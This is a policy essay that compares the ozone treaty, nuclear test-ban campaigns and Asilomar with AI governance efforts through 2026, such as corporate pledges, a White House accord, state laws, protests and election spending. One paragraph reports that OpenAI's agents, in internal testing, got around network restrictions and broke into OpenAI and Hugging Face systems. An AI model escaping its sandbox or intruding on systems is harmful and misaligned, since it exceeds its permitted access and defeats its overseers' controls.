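Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. One chlorine atom can destroy many molecules of ozone, because the reaction does not use up the chlorine. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground and cause more skin cancer.

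The real order of events was less tidy than in the conventional account, which Pielke sums up in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*. In that account, the science became certain, the public demanded action, governments responded, and companies then invented substitutes.

Americans began to give up CFC sprays before anyone had measured damage to the ozone layer. In November 1974, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission to ban them, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges* (1975). The commission refused the following July for lack of evidence. But NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest* records that by then Johnson Wax, the country's fifth-largest aerosol maker, had announced that it would stop using CFCs, and Oregon had banned them in sprays.

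The US Environmental Protection Agency's press release *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) reports that CFC releases from aerosols fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977. This 41 per cent drop came before the federal ban took effect. Some manufacturers may have been preparing for the ban, which federal agencies proposed in October 1976, but Johnson Wax had acted sixteen months before the proposal.

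The stakes were modest compared with those of later disputes. The CPSC reported an official estimate that the ban might cost the aerosol industry $169 million to $267 million a year for four years, and that consumers might save money.

### Why DuPont changed sides

The chemical company DuPont had more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. According to Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) in *There's Money in the Air*, the loss of the aerosol market left American producers with more factories than they needed. Competition kept real prices flat for over a decade, and the most common CFCs earned little profit. European governments rejected a ban like the American one, and companies there kept selling CFCs for aerosol sprays.

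DuPont initially resisted further regulation, and helped to organise a lobby group against the EPA's 1980 proposal to regulate other uses of CFCs. The public had lost interest once the sprays changed, and few shoppers would give up their refrigerators, though they could easily choose another deodorant. New estimates also put the likely loss of ozone at only 2 to 4 per cent. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

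In 1985 British scientists reported a seasonal "hole" in the ozone layer over Antarctica, a much larger loss than anyone had predicted. Environmental groups called for immediate cuts. DuPont's own scientists concluded that rising production would significantly reduce ozone, and the manager responsible for the issue expected strict American rules unless the industry acted first. In September 1986 the company announced its support for an international limit.

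DuPont also had a commercial reason. It expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much as the main CFCs, and few companies had the skill to make them. Customers would not pay those prices while CFCs remained on sale, so DuPont needed governments to create the market. A treaty would also bind DuPont's European rivals, which an American law could not do. The companies that used CFCs had little reason to fight controls hard, because the chemicals were a small part of their costs. If a $500 refrigerator contained $1 worth of CFC, a substitute at five to ten times the price would add only $4 to $9.

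The small number of producers helped again once the treaty existed. Falkner (2005) describes in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* how thirteen companies from around the world pooled their safety testing of substitutes while still competing to sell them. DuPont spent about $70 million on research into substitutes in the late 1970s and at least another $75 million in 1988 and 1989.

### The Montreal Protocol

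The European Community was the main opponent of a treaty. Benedick (2005), the former chief American negotiator, told the US Senate that his team once came across an official Community instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer. Even so, in September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by the end of the century.

The treaty penalised countries that stayed out by restricting trade with them. UNEP's *Article 4* required members to ban imports of CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. Members also had to list products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, and later stop importing those from non-members. Brack, who studied these rules, notes that a non-member could be exempted by showing that it kept to the treaty's limits. Negotiators later disagreed about whether the main purpose was to get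 more countries to join or to stop factories moving to countries that had not. Either way, the rules gave governments and companies a reason to comply.

In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, Haas (1992) credits the ozone treaty to an "epistemic community", a network of experts who agree about what causes a problem and what governments should do about it. Atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials in several countries gathered evidence, briefed governments and companies, and gained influence over official decision-making. Haas argues that they changed the situation for all other governments and companies by winning over the United States and DuPont.

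Grundmann (2002), in *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists*, doubts that scientific agreement led to the treaty. When governments signed it, scientists still had no accepted explanation for the ozone hole. He gives more credit to public concern and to a few outspoken scientists such as Rowland, whom many colleagues had considered an extremist. The American delegation used the press to raise expectations abroad. American environmentalists got so much attention in Britain that the British government asked the US State Department to restrain them.

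Part of this dispute is about labels. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart of Haas's network, includes Rowland and Molina as well as Benedick, so the advocates Grundmann credits belonged to the network Haas describes. Haas and Grundmann still disagree about whether governments acted because experts agreed or because the public was worried.

Germany does not fit Grundmann's argument well. By his own count, the German press published only two reports on the subject in the weeks before the treaty, while the *New York Times* alone published eight, yet West Germany signed too. The American public seems to have mattered most in the 1970s, when it made CFCs less profitable. A much smaller group later settled the terms of the treaty.

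Expert agreement became more important after 1987. A scientific panel reported in March 1988 that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. In 1990 the treaty's members agreed to end production by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries switch. But DuPont did not get everything it wanted. Congress taxed windfall profits from the remaining CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes, and electronics companies switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions instead of waiting for DuPont's new product.

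### Pugwash and the test ban

Nuclear arms control also had a small private network, but it worked alongside some of the largest protest movements of the century. In 1957, two years after Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell issued a manifesto on nuclear war, 22 scientists met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. They came from both sides of the Cold War and spoke as individuals, so they could try out ideas without committing their governments.

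Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, notes that the Pugwash conferences grew into a loose set of national groups that organised themselves and raised money in different ways, even though Russell and Einstein favoured world government. Besides relying on private meetings, Russell founded the Committee of 100, which organised civil disobedience in Britain.

Fallout made nuclear testing a public issue in the 1950s. In 1954 radioactive ash from the Castle Bravo test fell on a Japanese fishing boat. All 23 crew members became ill, and one died. More than 30 million people in Japan signed petitions against the bomb. In St Louis, parents sent in their children's milk teeth so that scientists could measure strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests that builds up in bones and teeth. The American group SANE had about 25,000 members within a year of its founding in 1957,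 and Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament held marches of tens of thousands.

The historian Lawrence Wittner uses government records in *Confronting the Bomb* (2009) to show that leaders noticed public opinion. President Eisenhower remarked in 1958 that world opinion was more powerful than thermonuclear weapons in obliging the United States to follow certain policies. Late that year, the three nuclear powers of the time stopped testing for almost three years.

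Protest could not settle how to detect cheating on a test ban. Instruments abroad could pick up an explosion in the atmosphere, but a small one underground looked much like an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted to inspect suspicious sites, which the Soviet Union regarded as spying. At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested sealed automatic earthquake detectors, which would reduce the number of inspections needed. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, partly accepted the idea but offered no more than three inspections a year, while the Americans wanted at least seven. In August 1963 the two countries agreed to ban tests everywhere except underground.

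Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who had helped to found SANE, carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev, then helped to run a public campaign for the Senate to approve the treaty. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also frightened both leaders, so neither the protesters nor the scientists can take all the credit.

The treaty removed most of the fallout, and much of the public then lost interest. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before. Campaigners had given governments a stronger reason to stop contaminating children's milk than to stop developing bombs.

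### The freeze

The nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s wanted both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. About a million people rallied for a freeze in New York in June 1982, and nine of the ten states that held referendums on it that year voted in favour. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983 by 278 votes to 149, but the Senate did not. Millions of western Europeans marched against new American missiles that autumn, but NATO still deployed them.

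The campaign therefore failed by its own standard, but there is good evidence that it worried the White House. President Reagan, whose officials had talked about prevailing in a nuclear war, began saying in 1982 that such a war could not be won and must never be fought. Robert McFarlane, later his national security adviser, told Wittner that the administration thought the freeze threatened its weapons programme and possibly Reagan's re-election.

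The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf, in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), concludes that protest helped push American presidents into arms talks. It made refusing to negotiate more likely to lose them votes and strengthened the position of members of Congress and officials who already wanted to talk. This conclusion is about starting negotiations, not completing them. Studies of American environmental protest also found stronger effects at an early stage, on congressional hearings, than on laws.

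Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) argues that scientists who met Westerners at Pugwash and elsewhere influenced Soviet policy through direct access to the leadership. The centralised state gave outsiders few ways to influence policy, but a top leader who agreed with them could impose the change quickly, without having to worry about elections. In 1986 the NRDC, which had petitioned against CFC sprays twelve years earlier, reached an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place earthquake detectors near the main Soviet test site. The agreement made it harder to claim that Moscow would never allow monitoring on its territory.

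In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based intermediate-range missiles, including the ones Europeans had marched against. Reagan had proposed this in 1981 as protests spread across Europe, but the Soviet Union did not accept until Mikhail Gorbachev was in power. Wittner gives the peace movement much of the credit, whereas Reagan's admirers credit the decision to deploy the American missiles. Evangelista's argument explains why private persuasion could matter so much in Moscow. Such persuasion would be less effective in a country where a legislature, several companies and an army could each resist the leader's decision.

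### The pause on gene splicing

The biologists had the strongest claim to have acted without public pressure. In the early 1970s they learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, making recombinant DNA. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to put genes from an animal tumour virus into a bacterium related to ones in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people.

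In July 1974 Berg and others in the field published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until they could meet to discuss the risks. Nobody had been harmed, and Berg admitted that the pause might delay or prevent worthwhile research. As far as anyone can tell, scientists respected the pause.

The meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Sundaram recounts that in three days the participants agreed to match the strictness of a laboratory's precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. They also agreed to use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory, and to keep postponing the most dangerous work, such as experiments with DNA from disease-causing organisms.

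The attendees included about 150 molecular biologists, a handful of lawyers and one bioethicist. The few journalists there had agreed to hold back their reports. The organisers left biological warfare and gene therapy off the agenda, which made agreement easier but excluded some of the most serious potential misuses of the technique. The Soviet Union, which sent scientists to the meeting, was at the time secretly expanding a biological weapons programme that went on to use genetic engineering.

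In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, issued guidelines based largely on the Asilomar recommendations. The guidelines applied to researchers it funded, and a laboratory that broke them could lose its grants. Most academic biologists depended on federal funding, so the NIH could enforce the guidelines without a new law. Private companies could choose whether to follow them.

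A dominant funder can therefore be a useful regulator, even if its dominance has drawbacks elsewhere. It can set a common standard quickly, as long as most people doing the dangerous work need its money.

### What the residents of Cambridge decided

Nobody had consulted the people who lived near the laboratories. In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for moderately hazardous recombinant DNA work in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some of its biologists objected, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings. The city council asked for a three-month pause on the riskier experiments, which it later extended. It also appointed a review board of residents, none of whom worked on recombinant DNA. The members included a nurse, an engineer and a heating-oil dealer.

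The board spent more than 100 hours on the question, visited laboratories and listened to scientists on both sides cross-examine each other. In January 1977 it recommended letting the research continue under the federal guidelines, with extra safeguards. The council wrote both into law the following month. The law set up a local safety committee, applied to companies as well as universities, and banned the most hazardous class of experiment from the city.

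The residents did not stop the research, as some biologists had feared they would. Their law also covered companies, which the federal guidelines did not bind. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, perhaps partly because companies knew what rules they would face. But Cambridge is only one city, and its residents had an unusual number of scientists they could question.

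In 1977 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate the research, but none passed. Critics suspect that the scientists called their own meeting partly to keep control of the rules. They could have wanted that control and still been genuinely concerned about safety, and the threat of outside regulation may have helped them agree.

Asilomar is weaker evidence about managing an extreme danger than its reputation suggests. By the end of the 1970s most biologists thought the risks of ordinary gene splicing were much lower than they had feared, and the NIH relaxed its guidelines. Nobody knows whether the rules prevented a disaster. Scientists agreed to wait for a few months when little money was at stake, but nobody tested whether they would have held back for decades from something very profitable.

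### How far AI resembles the earlier cases

| | Ozone | Nuclear tests | Gene splicing | Climate change | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Producers** | Fewer than six major companies | Three states, then four | Few laboratories at first | Billions of emitters | A handful of leading developers |
| **Substitutes** | Known but expensive | Underground tests | Weakened bacteria, safer laboratories | Many, at varying cost | Less capable AI, without the same benefits |
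| **Visibility of harm** | High after 1985 | High for fallout | None observed | Growing, but gradual | High for everyday harms, low for extinction |
| **Checking compliance** | Fairly easy | Easy above ground, hard for small tests below | Hard, except through funders | Fairly easy for fossil fuels | Possible for large data centres, hard for research |
| **Commercial stakes** | About $1 billion a year | Low, but high military stakes | Low in 1975 | Very high | Very high, with high military stakes |
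| **Time available** | 13 years from warning to treaty | 9 years from Castle Bravo to treaty | About 3 years from first warning to guidelines | Decades, with damage growing | Disputed, perhaps only a few years |

A small group could reach an agreement on ozone because a few companies made most of the CFCs, and the strongest of them expected to earn more from the replacements. Maxwell and Briscoe call such an alliance of environmentalists and profit-seeking companies "the green and the greedy". They argue that climate policy lacks this advantage because its costs fall heavily on particular industries while its benefits are spread widely. Those industries have a strong reason to organise against it, as they did against the American climate bill of 2009.

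Grundmann thinks this makes the ozone problem look easier than it was. CFC producers resisted regulation for almost two decades and said they had no affordable alternatives. Alternatives reached the market after governments forced producers to give up CFCs. If he is right, a lack of good substitutes is partly a result of weak rules. However, DuPont had identified possible substitutes by the late 1970s, so regulators were not relying entirely on future inventions.

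AI also has few producers. *Notes from the other existential risk* contrasts the billions of people who emit carbon with a few leading AI laboratories and a dozen or two important states, and suggests that AI might therefore be easier to control. But the number of producers will grow if the cost of training a given model keeps falling. The article also points out that restraint is harder to argue for with AI than with fossil fuels, because AI is claimed to offer benefits as large as a cure for cancer.

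The leading AI companies have no replacement for superintelligence that they could sell at a higher price. Under a halt like the one MIRI proposes, they could keep selling their existing models but would lose much of the growth their investors expect. A rule requiring safety tests is closer to the CFC case. A company that already tested its models well might support the rule because it would cost rivals more, just as DuPont supported limits that favoured its research.

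Trade restrictions may carry over better to AI. Advanced chips, like CFCs, come from only a few producers, and Forethought's plan would cut off AI-related trade with countries that broke its limits. But Montreal's members could judge an outsider's compliance from production and trade figures, whereas a government could hide an AI project among ordinary data centres. Cihon and colleagues add that states find it harder to agree on a new technology when a few of them have much more at stake or know much more about it, as with AI.

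The public's role would probably differ too. In MIT News' *What past environmental success can teach us about solving the climate crisis*, the atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon says that environmental action succeeds when a threat seems personal and perceptible and people believe there is a practical solution. Skin cancer and pictures of the ozone hole made the threat of ozone loss personal and perceptible. Losing control of a future AI system is not yet perceptible, although people can already see AI's effects on jobs or children.

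Asilomar shows that experts can agree before anyone sees any harm, but those experts mostly worked in universities and depended on a public funder. Many of the leading experts on advanced AI work for the companies that build it, and no public agency could stop a company's research by withdrawing a grant. AI experts would need much more outside support than the Asilomar scientists did to make a pause last.

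The first version of the Montreal Protocol was too weak to solve the ozone problem. Its members could strengthen it three years later because the damage grew slowly and scientists could measure it. A weak first agreement on AI might also help if it slowed the most dangerous work enough to give governments time to negotiate a stronger one.

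## The record so far on artificial intelligence

AI companies and governments have made several weak commitments since 2023 and have already loosened some of them, whereas the members of the ozone treaty tightened theirs.

A training course, a march or a private briefing produces a result only if it changes what a developer does. By that standard, both the insider strategy and the public one have achieved less than one might expect from their supporters' efforts.

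### Safety staff and government testers

For about a decade, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on groups that urged elite institutions to take AI risk seriously. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes how this supplied trained people to AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Transformer reports that safety researchers inside the companies obtained a significant share of computing power for their work. Critics worry that this work also helps the companies look responsible while they build ever more powerful systems.

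The companies would have hired some of these researchers anyway, because few customers will pay for a model that ignores instructions. They would have had less commercial reason to study whether a future system might deceive its makers. But Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told the Inquirer that many people in AI safety may be too cosy with the companies to propose anything that would hurt those companies much.

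Britain's AI Security Institute is a clearer success for insiders. It recruited technical staff from leading laboratories and tested new models, and other governments set up similar bodies. However, the institute depends on developers for access and cannot forbid a release. In the United States, the next administration kept the institute founded under President Biden but renamed it in 2025, dropping the word "safety".

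In June 2026 President Trump, who had rescinded Biden's order on AI, ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine the most advanced models before their release. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, suggests that he was reacting to the models' growing ability to carry out cyber-attacks. Although he had been hostile to the insiders' earlier work, he chose a similar measure once the danger became more obvious. This was easier because people who knew how to test models were already available.

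### Promises that companies can change

Insiders also hoped that companies would restrain themselves. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026 it weakened this pledge so that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

As in Grace's arms-race game, a company that expects its rivals to build anyway has a reason to build too, unless it thinks catastrophe is very likely. Anthropic's pledge may still have done some good while it lasted, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted similar safety policies. But Anthropic changed the terms before the pledge led to any costly pause that outsiders could see.

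In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly agreed. Grace had guessed that convincing the ten most relevant company leaders would be enough to slow AI considerably, so this was close to the best result an insider could hope for. But the only step Anthropic committed to taking on its own was to let outside evaluators work inside the company. In December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that the companies were still pressing ahead with more advanced models.

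A leading company may also have commercial reasons to want common rules, as DuPont did. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned companies against using safety fears to lobby for regulations that keep competitors out, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

On 29 September the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor would also check the monitoring, and a committee of the company's board would review the audits and make sure that problems are fixed. The Accord has no formal means of enforcement, though Trump called it "morally binding".

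The White House set the first deadlines on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, but only to "aim" to hold the board review by then. Several of the companies already had written safety policies and teams to carry them out, so the auditor is probably the most important addition. The Accord will have achieved something if an auditor's findings ever delay a release that a company wanted to make.

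In July 2026, during internal testing, OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach probably made the Accord seem urgent, since one of the Accord's controls is meant to stop models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways. The controls on biological and chemical threats resemble company policies that insiders had promoted for years, which suggests that their earlier work supplied much of the Accord's content.

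### How the Senate came to vote 99 to 1

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove this provision from its version.

The margin of the vote to remove the ban exaggerates how strongly senators opposed it. The outcome had depended on a handful of Republicans. One of them, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, wanted to protect musicians and children. She agreed with Ted Cruz, the ban's leading supporter in the Senate, on a five-year version, but then withdrew from the deal. Once the ban was certain to lose, even Cruz voted to remove it.

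Those Republicans heard objections to the ban from forty state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, child-safety groups, unions and conservative populists such as Steve Bannon. AI safety groups also objected, but by Leicht's account even PauseAI played a small part. State officials were defending their own powers and would presumably have fought the ban without help from anyone worried about extinction. The vote is therefore good evidence that many independent groups with different motives can win together, but much weaker evidence that an organised mass movement can, because such a movement hardly existed.

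The victory also did no more than keep the states free to act, and the administration has since tried to limit them in other ways. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists a December 2025 executive order that created a task force to sue states over their AI laws, a legislative framework, and a proposed FTC policy statement. None of these is a statute, but in May 2026 Colorado replaced its AI law before any court had ruled on lawsuits from Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department. The privacy group EPIC says the new version leaves out many important safety and testing requirements.

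### What the state laws require

In 2024, California's governor vetoed an ambitious AI safety bill by state senator Scott Wiener. He signed a milder Wiener bill in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, and it protects employees who warn about dangers. New York's governor signed a similar law by assembly member Alex Bores that December, after negotiating lower fines. Neither law requires developers to get permission before training a model.

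Insiders had more influence on these two laws than on the Senate vote. Small policy groups backed Wiener's bills, and Anthropic supported the second, which drew on a report by experts whom the governor had asked for advice. The leading developers already published much of what the law requires, so its immediate effect on them is probably modest. But it makes it harder for them to stop publishing, and Anthropic's weakened pledge shows why that might matter.

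In August 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering therapy by AI without a licensed professional. A law against an everyday harm like this can win votes from legislators who have never thought about superintelligence, but it gives nobody the right to inspect a dangerous training run.

State laws may have more influence by prompting Congress to act. Nat Purser, whose institute wants compulsory audits of leading developers, told AP that she had become more optimistic about federal regulation, partly because states were passing laws so aggressively. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would require incident reports and independent audits. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

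The bill as introduced would stop states from adding their own requirements in areas such as auditing and incident reporting. Lori Trahan, its Democratic co-author, is rewriting it so that stronger state laws would remain in force. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that her Republican co-author has not yet accepted the changes. Trahan would have much less to protect if the states had no laws of their own.

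### Small marches and large audiences

Protests about advanced AI remain small. More than 300 people marched through London in February 2026, and hundreds did so again in November, according to Yeni Safak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. Transformer estimated that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March. On 17 September, protesters marched in San Francisco again to demand a pause and a global treaty. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reported dozens of marchers, while Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen people at the morning rally.

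The September march was apparently no larger than the one in March, even though it took place two months after the Hugging Face breach, when the danger should have seemed more real. The comparison is slightly unfair because the March protest was on a Saturday and the September one on a Thursday. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, has said that people who really understand AI safety tend not to like protesting, but the crowds that rallied for the nuclear freeze did not have to understand how a warhead works.

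It is hard to connect any law or company decision to marches of this size. Residents who oppose data centres have achieved more. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that voters in 43 cities chose to restrict data centres in November. These votes have real consequences for builders, but residents would probably have objected to higher electricity bills and noise even if nobody had warned them about superintelligence.

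Congress has already responded to part of this anger without slowing AI down. On 1 December the House gave final approval to a bill that orders the federal energy regulator to protect households from the electricity costs of data centres. But the bill also limits reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act so that companies can build power supplies and other infrastructure faster. *Trump Gets His Permitting Overhaul As 46 Democrats Cross Over* (Lott, 2026) reports that the bill passed by 249 votes to 176. It would have failed if the 46 Democrats who supported it had voted against it. A coalition that formed around electricity costs could consider the bill a success, even if it helped companies build the computing power for larger models.

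Paid online video reaches far more people than marches do. ControlAI's own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, the Inquirer reports. A single paid collaboration with an established creator received 1.6 million. The Future of Life Institute, another AI safety group, has funded 30 video and media projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month.

Views still measure only activity, not its effects. Hank Green's science programme made a sponsored episode that 1.8 million people watched, but Green himself says he leans towards thinking it silly that AI would kill us. Another creator's video about an Anthropic experiment attracted few viewers until he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title. It then reached 10 million views, but nobody knows whether those viewers later contacted a representative or voted differently. Sponsors could at least give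 each video its own link for writing to a legislator and count how many people use it.

### What the election money bought

Two networks of political committees, both funded largely by people who make money from AI, fought over regulation in the 2026 elections. NDTV Profit reports their spending and results, and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports how much they had raised before election day.

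| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| **Aim** | Stricter regulation | Light federal regulation |
| **Prominent backers** | Anthropic | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg Brockman of OpenAI |
| **Raised** | $80 million | $125 million |
| **Spent** | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| **Candidates elected to Congress** | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races undecided |

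Leading the Future's candidates won more often, but many ran in safe seats and would have won without its support. Public First took on harder races, so its lower success rate does not mean it spent its money badly. To measure either network's influence, researchers would need to compare close races where it spent heavily with similar races that it ignored.

The networks' most direct fight was over Bores, who wrote New York's law and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him, and Public First spent $15 million to support him. He lost the Democratic primary in June. His opponents' spending may have caused his defeat, although his own side spent more. The defeat stirred up AI safety advocates and many of OpenAI's employees. Brockman, OpenAI's president, then cancelled a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future.

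Both networks later pulled back from most general-election races. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that they had put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general elections. According to The Intercept, they pulled back because the industry's money became a liability once it was clear how the public felt about AI and data centres.

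The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. But voters' stated reasons are weak evidence of why they voted as they did, and in earlier polls mentioned by HR NEWS, they did not yet rank AI high among the issues deciding their votes. The president's party also usually loses seats in midterm elections, so the Democrats would probably have gained seats even if AI had not been an issue.

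AI seems more likely to have influenced what the winners promised. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, describe successful candidates in Texas, Ohio and elsewhere who campaigned on unease about data centres. In Florida, Leading the Future's main committee spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor. He then endorsed state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. This fits the idea that donations have less influence when an issue is salient.

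The result is only partly a victory for the public route, because Anthropic gave half of the $80 million that Public First raised. Wiener, who won a House seat, and other new members who support regulation had help from a company that would have to obey the rules they write. They may prove as independent as Donalds. But if Anthropic opposes a stricter law, they will have to choose between the law and their largest source of outside support.

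### When AI workers object

The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* fits both strategies. Its signatories are insiders, but an open letter also appeals to people outside the companies and can embarrass managers who ignore their staff.

AI workers have some power that marchers lack, because experienced researchers are hard to replace. Brockman's cancelled donation suggests that their objections can change an executive's mind. However, slowing down could make a company lose its lead, while cancelling a donation does it no harm. The companies were still pressing ahead in December, so the letter had not yet brought about a general slowdown. Amodei's essay has almost the same title as the letter, so the employees may have been pushing at least one chief executive in a direction he already favoured.

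### Two readings of the attack on Altman's home

Opponents and supporters of a popular movement drew opposite conclusions from the petrol bomb attack on Altman's home in April 2026. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed inflammatory language from "doomers". Transformer suggested that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of warning of extinction before building a broad coalition that could direct people's fear and anger into politics.

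Some facts fit Lehane's account. The suspect had reportedly written online about existential risk from AI and posted on PauseAI's chat server. The PauseAI posts also somewhat weaken Transformer's account, because he had already found a group that campaigned peacefully. But posting on a server is not much like working on a local campaign with people who would notice if a member started talking about violence.

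Neither account explains the reaction. AI safety groups condemned the attack, while many people with no obvious connection to them celebrated it on social media. These people seem to have been angry at a rich executive, whether or not they had heard of superintelligence. Within 48 hours police also arrested two people over shots fired at the house. The two reportedly had no connection to the first suspect, and police released them while the investigation continued.

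Leicht had feared that extreme acts would ruin the reputation of AI safety experts. Seven months after the attack, candidates who favoured stricter rules did well, and a group the industry calls doomers helped elect ten of them to Congress. The attack does not appear to have done lasting damage to the experts' reputation, although nobody seems to have measured trust in them before and after it.

### What incidents did that campaigns could not

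The Hugging Face breach had a more visible effect on OpenAI than any march. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the company had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The breach's effect on the government is less clear. Baker Botts says federal enforcement pressure grew after a series of such breaches, and mentions an FTC investigation into several AI companies. But another Axios report, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*, says the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach.

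Congress did not pass a law in response. By mid-September, it had essentially lost its chance to act before the election, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Members already had plenty of bills by then, and more have followed. One would require companies to be able to shut down their systems, and another, from Senator Bernie Sanders, would ban superintelligence. Members still disagree about which ideas should become law.

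Campaigners who wanted to keep advanced chips out of China met strong opposition from the chip maker Nvidia. In 2025 Nvidia lobbied against a measure to restrict chip exports, and Congress left it out of the annual defence bill.

Within about a month, congressional leaders had agreed to add three chip measures to the new defence bill. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, they would restrict sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China and help officials track where exported chips go. The measures had not become law by 4 December, but they probably will, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The clearest binding federal step on AI in the weeks around the election was an interim rule that the Commerce Department issued on 16 November to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips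 through data centres abroad.

The scandal was not enough by itself. Insiders had spent months preparing the three measures, which needed only small changes, and the election gave Republican leaders a reason to act while they could still set the terms. If supporters had started drafting in November, the defence bill would probably have passed before they finished.

These measures are meant to keep the United States ahead of China, and their supporters do not want American companies to slow down. But the measures could help with a later agreement, since a treaty like the one MIRI proposes would require knowing where advanced chips are. Or China could respond to them by developing its own chips faster, which would make such a treaty harder to enforce.

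International talks have produced even fewer binding commitments. In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, with a first meeting due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). After Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentioned this. Either leader could quickly abandon such an informal understanding. On the same trip, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI.

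Supporters of a federal AI law will have a better chance in the new Congress, but with 56 Democratic senators they will still need at least four Republicans to end debate. If Trump vetoes the law, they will need 67 senators and, if every member votes, 290 representatives to override him, which means at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. A new House caucus on AI safety has members from both parties, but only about two dozen in all.

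In early December a group called Irreplaceable began a campaign, costing at least $1 million, to halt all development of the most advanced AI. Its model is the nuclear freeze campaign, whose resolution never passed the Senate.
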